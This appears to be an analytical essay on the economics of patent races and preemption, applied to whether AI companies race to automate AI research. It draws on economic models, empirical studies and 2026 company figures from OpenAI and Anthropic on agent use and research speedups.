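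The next table shows which assumptions determine whether a small lead decides the race. It gives the value of making the discovery today, relative to doing no research while the rival continues, at a discount rate of 10%. The first two columns assume that a successful entrant shares the market with the incumbent, and the other two assume that the winner takes the whole market and earns $10 million a year.

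| Rival's hazard rate (per year) | Incumbent's gain, shared market ($ million) | Entrant's gain, shared market ($ million) | Incumbent's gain, whole market ($ million) | Entrant's gain, whole market ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 40 | 50 | 100 |
| 20% | 40 | 40 | 67 | 100 |
| 50% | 50 | 40 | 83 | 100 |
| Immediate success | 60 | 40 | 100 | 100 |

The incumbent's $30 million in the first row is the difference between two outcomes. If the incumbent does no research, it earns $10 million a year until the entrant succeeds and $4 million a year afterwards, which is worth $70 million today. If it makes the discovery itself, it earns $10 million a year permanently, which is worth $100 million today.

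Gilbert and Newbery's conclusion holds only when the firms would share the market and the rival is likely to succeed soon (in this example, within five years on average). When the winner takes the whole market, Reinganum's conclusion holds unless the rival's success is immediate, but the difference between the firms' gains shrinks as the rival gets faster. Against a rival that is likely to succeed in about four months, the incumbent would gain $97 million and the entrant $100 million. AI companies often overtake one another, so this is a further reason to expect cannibalization to cause little delay.

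The incumbent's advantage also depends on how fiercely two firms would compete if they shared the market. Riordan and Salant (1994), in *Preemptive Adoptions of an Emerging Technology*, studied two firms choosing when to adopt a technology that keeps improving. If the firms compete by cutting prices, one of them makes every adoption, but the cost of staying ahead uses up all its profits. This need not happen when competition is less severe, such as when firms choose how much to produce and let the price adjust.

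Gilbert and Newbery's argument also holds only if winning keeps the entrant out. If the entrant can find another route to a similar product, the incumbent pays for the research and still shares the market. The late adoption that Igami found among disk drive incumbents fits Reinganum's view better.

### Do firms respond to their rivals?

Drug companies are a common textbook example of patent races. At least 12 ACE inhibitors, a type of blood-pressure drug, reached the market, which could mean that companies were racing for the same discovery. Cockburn and Henderson (1994), in *Racing To Invest?*, tested this idea with confidential data from ten companies covering more than 17 years. They compared spending on individual research programmes, such as the search for one type of drug, because a company's total budget would hide a race for any particular discovery.

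If the companies were in winner-takes-all races, higher spending by one should have led its rivals to spend more, and each company's successes should have left less for the others to find. Cockburn and Henderson found neither. After they allowed for events that affected every company, such as scientific breakthroughs, rivals' spending was only weakly related. In *Risk and Return* (OHE, 1999), a collection on the economics of drug research, Cockburn reported that a programme's spending depended almost entirely on what the company had spent on it the year before. He also reported that companies whose competitors were 10% more productive than average, measured by important patents per research dollar, were themselves about 2% more productive.

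This suggests that the companies learned from one another's research, and that there were many discoveries to make rather than one reward. The weak link between rivals' spending is less informative because, as Cockburn points out, it could also arise if companies gave up whenever a competitor had a head start, as ε-preemption predicts. The study covers only drug discovery, and companies may compete differently during clinical trials.

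Disk drive manufacturers responded more clearly to their position in the race. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that firms behind the technological leader innovated more than the leader did, and presented this as support for Reinganum. The finding fits Doraszelski's later model equally well, since a follower may work harder because it has ground to make up or because it has fewer sales to replace. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) cites work by Khanna and by Czarnitzki and Kraft, who also found that followers tried harder to catch up.

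Disk drive leaders were not always so easy to overtake. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* tested a model with several generations of drives on data from 1977 to 1997. It found that leadership persisted in mature generations, where small firms licensed out their innovations. When small firms pioneered a new generation or improved a young one, they sold the innovations themselves. A follower's chances may therefore depend on both how far behind it is and whether the technology is about to change.

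### How much the loser keeps

Patent races are hard to study because a losing firm may leave no record. Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, identified some of the losers from patent applications. US applications normally stay secret for 18 months, so two firms can apply to patent the same invention without knowing about each other. Thompson and Kuhn counted two applications as a race if they arrived within this period and the examiner rejected part of the later one because the earlier one already covered it.

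By this measure, 10–11% of patents were in races, including about 16% in computing and 5% in biotechnology. To measure the effect of winning, Thompson and Kuhn compared patents filed within six months of each other, where the order was close to random. Winners did 14% more follow-on research, judging by how often their later patents cited the original one. Citations are an imperfect measure of research, but winners' later work was also closer to the original invention, while losers tended to move to neighbouring ideas.

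About 67% of those who lost a race still obtained a patent, although it covered less than they had asked for. Winning or losing a single race had no detectable effect on a company's total research spending or profits, because large companies take part in many races and win about half of the close ones. A company that stakes most of its budget on one race can't rely on other wins to offset a loss.

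Scientists also race, mostly for recognition. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require these researchers to deposit their results before publication in a shared database, which keeps them hidden for some months. This let Hill and Stein identify 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which teams had independently finished the same work before either result became public.

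The losing papers received 21% fewer citations than the winning ones, or about 44% of the pair's total. They were only 2.6% less likely to be published, but nearly 20% less likely to be published in a top-ten journal. Scientists who lost a race also received 20% fewer citations to their later work, and novices received 34% fewer.

None of these rewards was entirely winner-takes-all, though parts of them came close. The first firm to apply for a patent normally gets every claim that both firms wanted. Leading journals rarely, if ever, accept a paper submitted after a competitor has published the same result. The losers still did fairly well because they could patent the rest of their invention or publish elsewhere.

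Both studies may understate the damage from falling far behind, because Thompson and Kuhn could not observe firms that quit early, and Hill and Stein's main results cover teams that had already finished. Hill and Stein also found that teams that lost after collecting their data but before depositing a result took 1.4 years longer to deposit than teams that lost after depositing. Many used the time to broaden their projects and build on the winner's findings, which offset some of the larger penalty for being late.

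Structural biologists overestimated how much they would lose if a competitor published first. Hill and Stein asked 822 of them to imagine this happening. On average, they predicted they would get 59% fewer citations than the winner, nearly three times the measured loss. They also put the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27%, when it was about 3%. People who overestimate both the chance of losing and the harm it does will race harder than the actual prize justifies.

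## Why automated AI research is worth securing first

Unlike the winner of an ordinary patent race, who gets a product to sell, a company that automates AI research gets a faster way of doing research, which it can use to improve its own research tools. An early success may therefore speed up everything the company does afterwards. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that for this reason "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

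If Amodei is right, the prize for automating AI research first is much larger than for most inventions. Its size depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one and how quickly rivals can copy the results.

### How a small lead grows

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, writes the feedback as an equation:

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

F is the capability of a company's AI, and dF/dt is how fast it rises. F is 0 when AI can automate machine learning engineering and 1 when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan calls the time between the two the takeoff period. K is the company's computing power (compute), and x is the share it uses for capabilities research. The exponent ε is below 1 because extra compute brings diminishing returns. Gan sets ε at ½, so a company has to quadruple its research compute to double dF/dt.

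The feedback comes from research productivity, φ(F), which is how much progress a company gets from a given amount of research compute. Better AI does better research, so φ rises with F. In Gan's example, φ rises tenfold over the 18-month takeoff, and compute doubles every six months. These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates.

By month 18, the company has eight times as much compute, which makes research 2.8 times as fast, and higher productivity speeds it up another tenfold. Capability therefore rises about 28 times as fast at the end as at the beginning. Half of the total gain comes in about the first 15 months, and the other half comes in the last three.

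The next table applies Gan's equation to a leader and two possible followers. One follower is three months behind in everything, including compute. The other starts its takeoff three months late but has as much compute as the leader. Each figure is the percentage of the whole takeoff that a company has completed.

| Month | Leader | Follower three months behind in everything | Follower with equal compute |
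|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| 9 | 18 | 10 | 12 |
| 12 | 29 | 18 | 22 |
| 15 | 49 | 29 | 38 |
| 18 | 100 | 49 | 71 |

When the leader finishes, the follower that trails in everything is only halfway there. The capability gap has grown from 6 percentage points in month 6 to 51 in month 18, but the follower is still three months behind. The feedback cannot lengthen this delay, because the follower goes through the same acceleration three months later.

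With equal compute, the follower closes most of the time gap and finishes only about a month after the leader. With twice the leader's compute, it would finish in month 15.7, ahead of the leader. A head start in automating research is therefore less secure than the capability gap suggests, at least against a rival with plenty of chips.

### Which gap the prize depends on

In Gan's model, a company's chance of winning depends only on how far ahead it is in time, however large the gap in capability becomes. Each month of head start multiplies its odds of winning by about 1.08, so a company three months ahead of a single rival has a 56% chance of winning. Gan chose the size of this effect, rather than measuring it, so that the companies in the model would put half their compute into research.

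In practice, both gaps probably matter. The gap in capability determines how much more the leader earns each month, and the gap in time determines how many months this lasts. If having the best model brought in an extra $2 billion a month, a three-month lead would be worth about $6 billion, and the extra income would end when rivals caught up.

The lead would be worth far more if the leader could use those months to do something the follower couldn't undo, such as buying up scarce chips or tying customers into long contracts. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* warns that a small advantage in technical skill could give a company far more power over the world than its rivals have.

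The value of a lead also depends on what happens after the takeoff. If progress levels off, a follower three months behind catches up three months later. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes another possibility, in which growth speeds up for a while and then settles at a steady rate much faster than before. The same three-month gap then means a larger gap in capability for as long as the faster growth lasts. The follower would have 84% of the leader's capability if capability doubled every year, but only 12.5% if it doubled every month.

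### When the feedback fades

Gan assumes that better AI makes research much more productive. But ideas also tend to get harder to find as a field advances, so each improvement has to speed up research enough to make up for this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a condition for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in staff or compute:

return to research × research gained from better AI × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

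The return to research compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. The paper puts this return at about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year. Using a published index of AI capability, the paper estimates the last term at about 6.5. The middle term must therefore be at least 0.15, so one more point on the index must make research at least 15% more productive.

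The paper's best guess is that the actual gain has been about 9% per point. Between February 2025 and spring 2026, Anthropic's models improved by about 16 points, and its engineers came to report that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9% per point. The engineers probably overestimated the gain, so the true figure may be lower. But the gain per point seems to be rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

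Feedback that is too weak to keep progress accelerating can still be valuable. With a gain of 9% per point, the left side of the condition is a little under 0.6. In the same model, feedback of this strength would eventually make progress more than twice as fast as growth in staff and compute could alone. A company that had it several months before its rivals would gain a real lead, but the lead would stop growing once they had it too.

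People can also limit the speed of research. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, says that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a version for research. With unlimited compute, the most research that a company can do is:

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

L is the research a company's staff could do without AI, and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. The symbol σ, which lies between 0 and 1 here, measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. If extra work cannot make up for the shortfall at all (σ close to 0), automating 90% of tasks makes research at most ten times as fast. The limit rises to twenty times at 95% and a hundred times at 99%. The last few tasks therefore matter most, and a company that automates them first could pull well ahead of a rival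 that is only slightly less automated.

Anthropic has already run into this limit. Its AI writes code faster than people can check it, so human review has become a bottleneck. The company now also uses an AI reviewer, which it estimates would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website. Its staff also have far more ideas than they can pursue. Toner and colleagues describe another possible scenario in which researchers keep finding that progress requires some new kind of work that AI cannot do yet. Progress could then be fast but still depend on people.

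If AI did take over all the work, compute could become the main limit, because researchers have to run experiments to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu used the elasticity of substitution to measure how far extra research labour, human or AI, can replace compute. If the elasticity is above 1, good researchers can largely make up for a shortage of chips, for example by designing better experiments. If it is below 1, they cannot, and a company with a fixed stock of chips would get explosive growth only if each improvement made the next one proportionally easier. If improvements did that, human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI.

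Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from 2014–2024 data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and got contradictory results. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Using raw compute, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would allow an explosion. But the largest models also grew, so an experiment close to their size became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted these experiments instead, the elasticity was about zero, and the feedback would stall.

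The data cannot settle which answer is right, because Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. The answer matters for preemption because with a high elasticity, the company with the best automated researchers can pull ahead on the chips it already has, while with a low one, the company with the most chips has the advantage.

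There may also be a limit to how many AI researchers can usefully work at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that no number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because some tests have to wait for the results of others. Likewise, a company that copied its AI researcher a million times would not get a million times as much research. If the tools for dividing up research improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, progress accelerates as simpler models predict. If the tools improve more slowly, the acceleration is weaker and may stop altogether.

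AI may speed up only some parts of research, which would produce a temporary speedup instead of a lasting one. Suppose two steps in training a model use equal amounts of compute. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, total compute falls by only 45%, and even unlimited progress on that step could not cut the original total by more than half. A leader's progress might therefore slow again, giving its rivals time to catch up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts the largest gains where results are easy to check, as when AI makes existing software run faster, and smaller gains in designing new kinds of model.

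Other models are more favorable to acceleration because they include more than software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one industry helps research in others and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other industries, and growth becomes infinite within six years. No real economy could do this, so the result means that growth becomes too fast for the model to describe. Bottlenecks do not prevent the explosion if automation spreads quickly enough. Trammell and Korinek review such models and conclude, more cautiously, that automating research alone would speed up an economic transformation but might not be enough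 to cause one.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives subjective estimates of the chance that each of three kinds of feedback could sustain acceleration on its own: about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip designs, and 80% for greater chip production. Only the software feedback takes place mainly inside an AI company. Chip makers also sell to its competitors, so the feedback most likely to sustain acceleration could speed up the whole industry without helping the company that automated its research first to stay ahead.

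### How quickly rivals catch up

A leader keeps its advantage only if its rivals cannot get the same results more cheaply. So far, followers in AI have caught up quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic reportedly spent just over 40% as much as OpenAI on rented compute in both 2024 and 2025. Its annualised revenue nevertheless rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, partly because of demand for coding agents. Anthropic used the new income to rent more compute, including an entire data centre belonging to xAI, another competitor. In this case, a follower benefited from the feedback loop in which a company earns more from better AI and can then buy more chips to improve its AI further.

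Followers may find chips harder to get in future. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, so a rival with enough money could still rent plenty. But OpenAI and Anthropic are increasing their compute faster than the industry as a whole. If their combined share started at 20% and grew by a third each year, it would reach about 80% within five years. The leaders could then keep an early lead because they had bought most of the chips, even if everyone knew how to automate research.

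Rivals can also learn from the leader's products. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can be much cheaper than working out independently how to produce those outputs. OpenAI has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models. Suppose a leader builds three generations of AI, each with the help of the one before, and then releases the third. A follower that learns enough from the third may be able to build a fourth without paying to develop the first two.

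This works only if the follower can use the model. A leader could keep its best model for its own research and sell a weaker one, or limit each customer's use. OpenAI already hides its models' full reasoning, partly to stop competitors from training on it. Toner and colleagues expect that companies may keep their best models to themselves for longer if automated research becomes important to their competitive advantage. The leader would then lose sales that could have paid for more chips, so secrecy may shrink its lead.

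Followers can also catch up by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In May 2026, Epoch AI described models like DeepSeek's as "not too far behind in quality", and as of December the best are some months behind the leading closed models. That lag is modest at an ordinary pace of progress, but in Gan's scenario, open-weight models three months behind would be only halfway through the takeoff when the leader finished.

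Until now, knowledge has also spread when people changed jobs, as when former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Trammell points out that AI systems doing research would presumably not be tempted to leave and start a competitor. If AI did most of the work, fewer people might understand a company's methods well enough to take them elsewhere. But a thief who copied an AI researcher's weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) would get the researcher as well as its results. Automation may therefore reduce the slow spread of knowledge through hiring but make a single theft far more damaging.

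The evidence so far suggests that a lead in AI lasts for months. The feedback does not lengthen a lead measured in time, rivals can make up for a late start with more compute, and they can learn from any model that the leader sells. But all of this evidence comes from a period when people still directed most AI research. The strongest reasons to expect a lasting lead are that a company could stop releasing its best models and buy most of the available chips, and no company has fully tried either.

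### Why rivals may choose the same research

If automated research offers the largest prize, rivals may concentrate on it even when some of them would do more good elsewhere. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, explain why using a model with two problems and two researchers. A researcher working alone on either problem has a chance p of solving it. Two working on the same problem have a combined chance q, less than 2p because some of their work overlaps. Solving the better problem is worth H, and the other is worth L.

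Someone who directed both researchers would put them on the better problem only if the second one added enough there to justify leaving the other problem alone:

(q − p) × H ≥ p × L

Competing researchers both choose the better problem whenever an equal chance of winning it is worth more than working alone on the other:

½ × q × H ≥ p × L

Suppose that the better problem is worth $150 million (H), the lesser one is worth $100 million (L), and each researcher has an independent 50% chance of solving the problem they work on. Two researchers on the same problem then have a 75% chance of solving it. Each can expect about $56 million from joining the other on the better problem and $50 million from working alone on the lesser one, so both choose the better problem. Their combined expected value is $112.5 million, compared with $125 million if they had split up.

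The second researcher raises the chance of solving the better problem by only 25 percentage points but gets half of the expected reward. Much of that reward would otherwise have gone to the first researcher, as in business stealing. Patents do not fix this because they give a researcher rights to a solution, not to the problem.

Preemption also leads researchers to take on good problems too soon, because a rival may solve them first. Hopenhayn and Squintani find that such effects over time can cause far larger losses than the overlap in the example. Part of the loss arises because, when one researcher succeeds, everyone else working on the problem has to pay to switch to another. AI companies may lose less from switching than drug companies, since they can use the same chips for a different experiment.

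Crowding is sometimes efficient. In the example, a single owner would also put both researchers on the better problem if it were worth at least twice as much as the other. Automated AI research could easily be worth that much more if it sped up all later research. Hopenhayn and Squintani add that concentrating everyone on the most valuable problem is efficient when efforts do not overlap and researchers can switch problems without loss. Waste is more likely to come from rivals choosing the same way of automating research than from all of them wanting to automate it.

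That choice may favour quick results. In *The direction of innovation*, Bryan and Lemus (2017) find that firms race towards easy projects even when harder ones would be more valuable. OpenAI and Anthropic have both heavily used coding agents, whose work a computer can often check. A company that instead spent years on a new kind of model might learn more, but it would risk falling behind before it had results.

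AI could make the crowding worse even among companies that ignore one another. Trammell notes that copies of the same AI model tend to share the same biases, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. AI researchers are currently much less varied than human ones, though developers may eventually be able to make them more varied than humans. If several companies let similar models choose their experiments, they could do the same research even if none of them was trying to get there first, so similar research programmes are weak evidence of preemption.

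## What AI companies invest in research automation and what they say about it

OpenAI and Anthropic have published the most detailed figures on how much of their research AI already does. Most of these figures measure the companies' use of AI agents, because usage is easier to measure than the speed of research. The figures don't show how much either company spends on automating research, and the two companies measure different things.

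### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set targets of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By OpenAI's definition, the intern can complete clearly specified research tasks while people direct it, and some of those tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. The full researcher would also set its own research questions. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reported that the company had made the full researcher its "North Star" for the next few years. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), published in September, announced that the company had met the first target, according to its own measurements.

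The table shows how some figures from the two companies changed during 2026. The October figures come from a second OpenAI report, which The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: agent-workdays for each human workday | 3.1 (August) | 5.7 (October) |
| OpenAI: median researcher's daily use of agents | over $600 (August) | $2,400 (October) |
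| OpenAI: success on tasks that take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| OpenAI: success on tasks that take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Anthropic: research and development work led by Claude | under 1% (February) | 26% (August) |

An agent-workday is eight hours of one agent running. It measures time, not output, so an agent that spends all day on a hopeless approach counts as much as one that finds a bug in the first hour. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

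The dollar figures value the agents' work at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, which are probably higher than its own running costs. Usage is very uneven. In August, the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) put the heaviest users at up to $23,000 a day by November. The median researcher's use roughly quadrupled between August and October, while average running time did not quite double. Researchers may have moved to more expensive models or had their agents do more per hour.

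The success rates come closer to measuring research, but they also have problems. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded and how long a person would have needed. The mix of tasks also changed during the year, so some of the improvement could come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. The agents' performance was also uneven. They passed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models).

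Most of the direction still comes from people. In the six months before September, more than half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI sampled ideas behind its GPT-6 Astra model, and the staff it interviewed credited them to people. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce some of the key insights.

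OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to the best agents. The median answer was 40%. If six people with agents do as much as ten without, each person's output has risen by about two thirds. This estimate is rough, because people may be reluctant to lose colleagues for reasons other than output, but the increase is much smaller than the growth in usage.

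### How much faster Anthropic's research has become

Anthropic's figures also shrink as they get closer to measuring actual progress. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, mostly because Claude wrote it. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Some of the code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors, a job the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

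The fourfold gain in output mentioned in the previous section was the median answer in a March poll of 130 research staff, who compared working with Claude Mythos Preview to having no AI. A gain that large would justify giving up three quarters of a team for access to agents, rather than 40%. The two companies' staff answered different questions about different models, which may partly explain the gap, but there is also good reason to distrust such self-reports. In May, METR (2026) criticised a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

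METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, based on an estimate of 1.9 times the historical rate on well-defined tasks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, which would mean that Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate without that help.

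The figures for code (eight times), reported output (four times) and progress (less than twice) have different baselines, so they are not strictly comparable. Still, a company would learn little from a rival's code count about how far ahead that rival was.

Anthropic says Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, and it plans to publish such measures regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt, with a person supervising. The index weights tasks by how long people spend on them and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. By a looser standard, AI collaborates on more than 90% of the work, according to Dunya News' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). OpenAI's success rates cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so comparing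 them with Anthropic's figures doesn't show which company has automated more.

Anthropic also sets thresholds for the risks of automated research, including one meant as an early warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold.

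### Google DeepMind and the start-ups

Google DeepMind has said less about its own research. In 2025 the company reported that one of its models had made its own training more efficient, according to Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said the same year that an automated AI researcher was a few years away. Neither statement shows how much of the company's research is now done by AI, and comparable figures for Chinese companies are even harder to find.

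Investors have also funded new companies to pursue self-improvement. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, both formerly of Google DeepMind, founded Ricursive Intelligence to build AI that designs the chips for the next generation of AI. The company raised $300 million at a $4 billion valuation less than two months after its first public announcement. A start-up that young has few researchers whose time it could save and little revenue to protect, so its investors were paying for the prospect of future profits. They could have invested without believing that only the first company to succeed would profit, because a better way to design chips could have many buyers.

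Some work on automating research needs very little money. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and has since left, published AutoResearch, a tool with only 630 lines of code. Large companies therefore can't rely on the basic idea to keep rivals out, and any lasting advantage would have to come from better models, more compute or methods they keep secret.

### What researchers expect

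Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen said it would amplify other risks, and six worried that the first organisation to automate research could improve too quickly for anyone else to catch up.

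The participants were not typical AI researchers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 took part. They found seven by searching the literature for terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and eight through conference workshops, several on related topics. The other ten came through personal networks and referrals from participants, who suggested people who had thought deeply about the subject or disagreed with them. Field and colleagues looked for dissenters, but people who consider the idea silly probably had less reason to spend an hour on it. One author devised the categories alone, and Claude sorted some of the answers into them.

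The participants disagreed more about how and when automation would happen. Those at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path of gradual improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Fifteen participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Several mentioned the length of tasks that AI can complete as a sign to watch. One company researcher guessed that AI was perhaps five doublings away from 40-hour tasks, which implies that it could then complete tasks of a little over an hour. By the following spring, METR had found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours, so more than three of those doublings had happened in well under a year.

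People at AI companies disagree widely about when AI research will be automated. According to Transformer, some staff thought in early 2026 that AI could plausibly automate their jobs by the end of the year. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in Import AI (2026) that he did not expect a model to train its own successor from start to finish in 2026. He thought it could happen within a year or two, at least for a model well short of the most advanced.

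Academics told Field and colleagues that their peers treat talk of an intelligence explosion as slightly disreputable, while company researchers said that their leaders encourage it. Some sceptics pointed out that companies have investors to impress, and participants at the companies said that strong believers often leave academia for industry. Preemption depends more on what the people who set the budgets believe than on which group is right. If the companies' leaders share their researchers' views, they expect a large prize.

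### Whether the spending shows preemption

OpenAI's figures allow a rough check on whether the company spends more on agents than their work could justify. If agents raise a researcher's output by two thirds, as the headcount survey suggests, they are worth two thirds of what the researcher costs. At $2,400 a day over 250 working days, agents cost $600,000 a year, so they would pay for themselves if a researcher cost the company about $900,000 a year. That is high but plausible for a researcher at a leading AI company. Expensive labour alone may therefore explain the median researcher's use of agents.

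The heaviest users are harder to explain this way. At the same cost per researcher, someone who uses $23,000 worth of agents a day would have to get the work of more than six additional people from them to break even. Perhaps some do; one participant in the interview study guessed that $100,000 of compute might replace $1 million of researchers' pay. But a company could also accept a large loss on such users if it expected to win a race by finishing a few months earlier.

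List prices are a fair measure of what internal use costs OpenAI if it could otherwise have sold the same computing time to customers. If the chips would have stood idle, the cost is far lower, and even heavy use could be inexpensive.

Customers provide another good reason to invest. The agents that OpenAI and Anthropic use in their laboratories are largely the same ones they sell. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude Code alone accounts for 4.5% of all public code changes on GitHub, a website where programmers share software, or about 2.6 million a week. A company that makes its agents better at programming gets a better product and a faster laboratory for the same money. It also gives rivals a chance to use the product in their own research, which is an odd thing to do if the main purpose is to keep them from automating first. (The sales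 do pay for more chips, so selling may still help a company to win.)

OpenAI's other departments offer a comparison with research, because companies are not racing to automate work such as recruitment. OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work* reports that median agent use among active users in research was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. It rose 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in the legal department. Agents evidently became useful enough for use to rise sharply even in departments where there was no race with rivals. The faster growth in research is consistent with a special effort to speed it up, but also with the simpler explanation that agents are especially good at the coding researchers do.

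OpenAI gives other reasons for automating its research. It wants to make advanced AI cheaper, and it hopes that an automated researcher could work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to follow human intentions and values. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a related argument from Pachocki, that the strongest case for training much smarter models quickly is "the need to build defensive systems". Pachocki also hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies agreed on shared safety standards, which suggests that finishing first is not his only concern.

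The safety motive is difficult to test. OpenAI sorts its agents' work by stage of research, such as designing experiments, writing code and analysing results, which does not show how much of the work served safety and how much served capabilities. The defensive argument also overlaps with preemption. Defences against another developer's dangerous AI are useful only if they are ready in time, so a company with no interest in profit could still feel that it had to automate AI research first.

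Companies make direct statements about rivals less often. Anthropic has warned about who would inherit the lead in a pause, and its redactions to METR's assessment show the same concern in practice. But wanting to protect a lead does not prove that Anthropic invested in order to gain it. OpenAI's September report does not list beating rivals among its reasons, which also proves little because companies have obvious incentives to give public-spirited reasons.

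A jump in investment after a rival's announcement would be better evidence. OpenAI's researchers used far more agents in October than in August, but the company began rolling out its own new model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September, which could explain the increase. OpenAI's target dates are not much help either. It chose them about a year before the first deadline and met that one on schedule, with no public sign that it had moved the date in response to a competitor. Rivals may have had little influence, or OpenAI may have already allowed for them when it chose an ambitious date.

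Another sign would be a company that moved compute from paying customers to research. Researchers in ten of the 25 interviews mentioned this trade-off as a reason to keep a capable model for internal use. OpenAI's published figures show shifts within research, including a move to other models after it restricted Astra in August, but not how much compute customers lost or gained.

Companies use some models internally before they sell them. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview before its wider release, and OpenAI used an internal model to produce a set of mathematical results in October. Researchers who told Field and colleagues that they expected more internal use most often cited preserving a competitive advantage, which came up in 12 interviews. But participants in 10 interviews cited the need for revenue and investment as a reason to release models. One start-up founder said that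 people overrate the chance of secrecy, because the companies have to raise billions of dollars every year and holding back a model is expensive.

Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected them to release such models publicly. The paper's summary gives a higher figure, with 17 of all 25 participants expecting AI companies or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for their own use. A delay before release is weak evidence of preemption by itself, because companies also need time for testing. OpenAI spent six months on safety work and other preparations before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Preemption would be a more convincing explanation if the delays, but not the testing, grew longer whenever a rival caught up.

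The public evidence therefore cannot separate preemption from companies' other motives. Customer demand and the cost of researchers could explain much of the current use of agents, and the rest could come from fear of rivals, hopes for safety research or a wish to impress investors.

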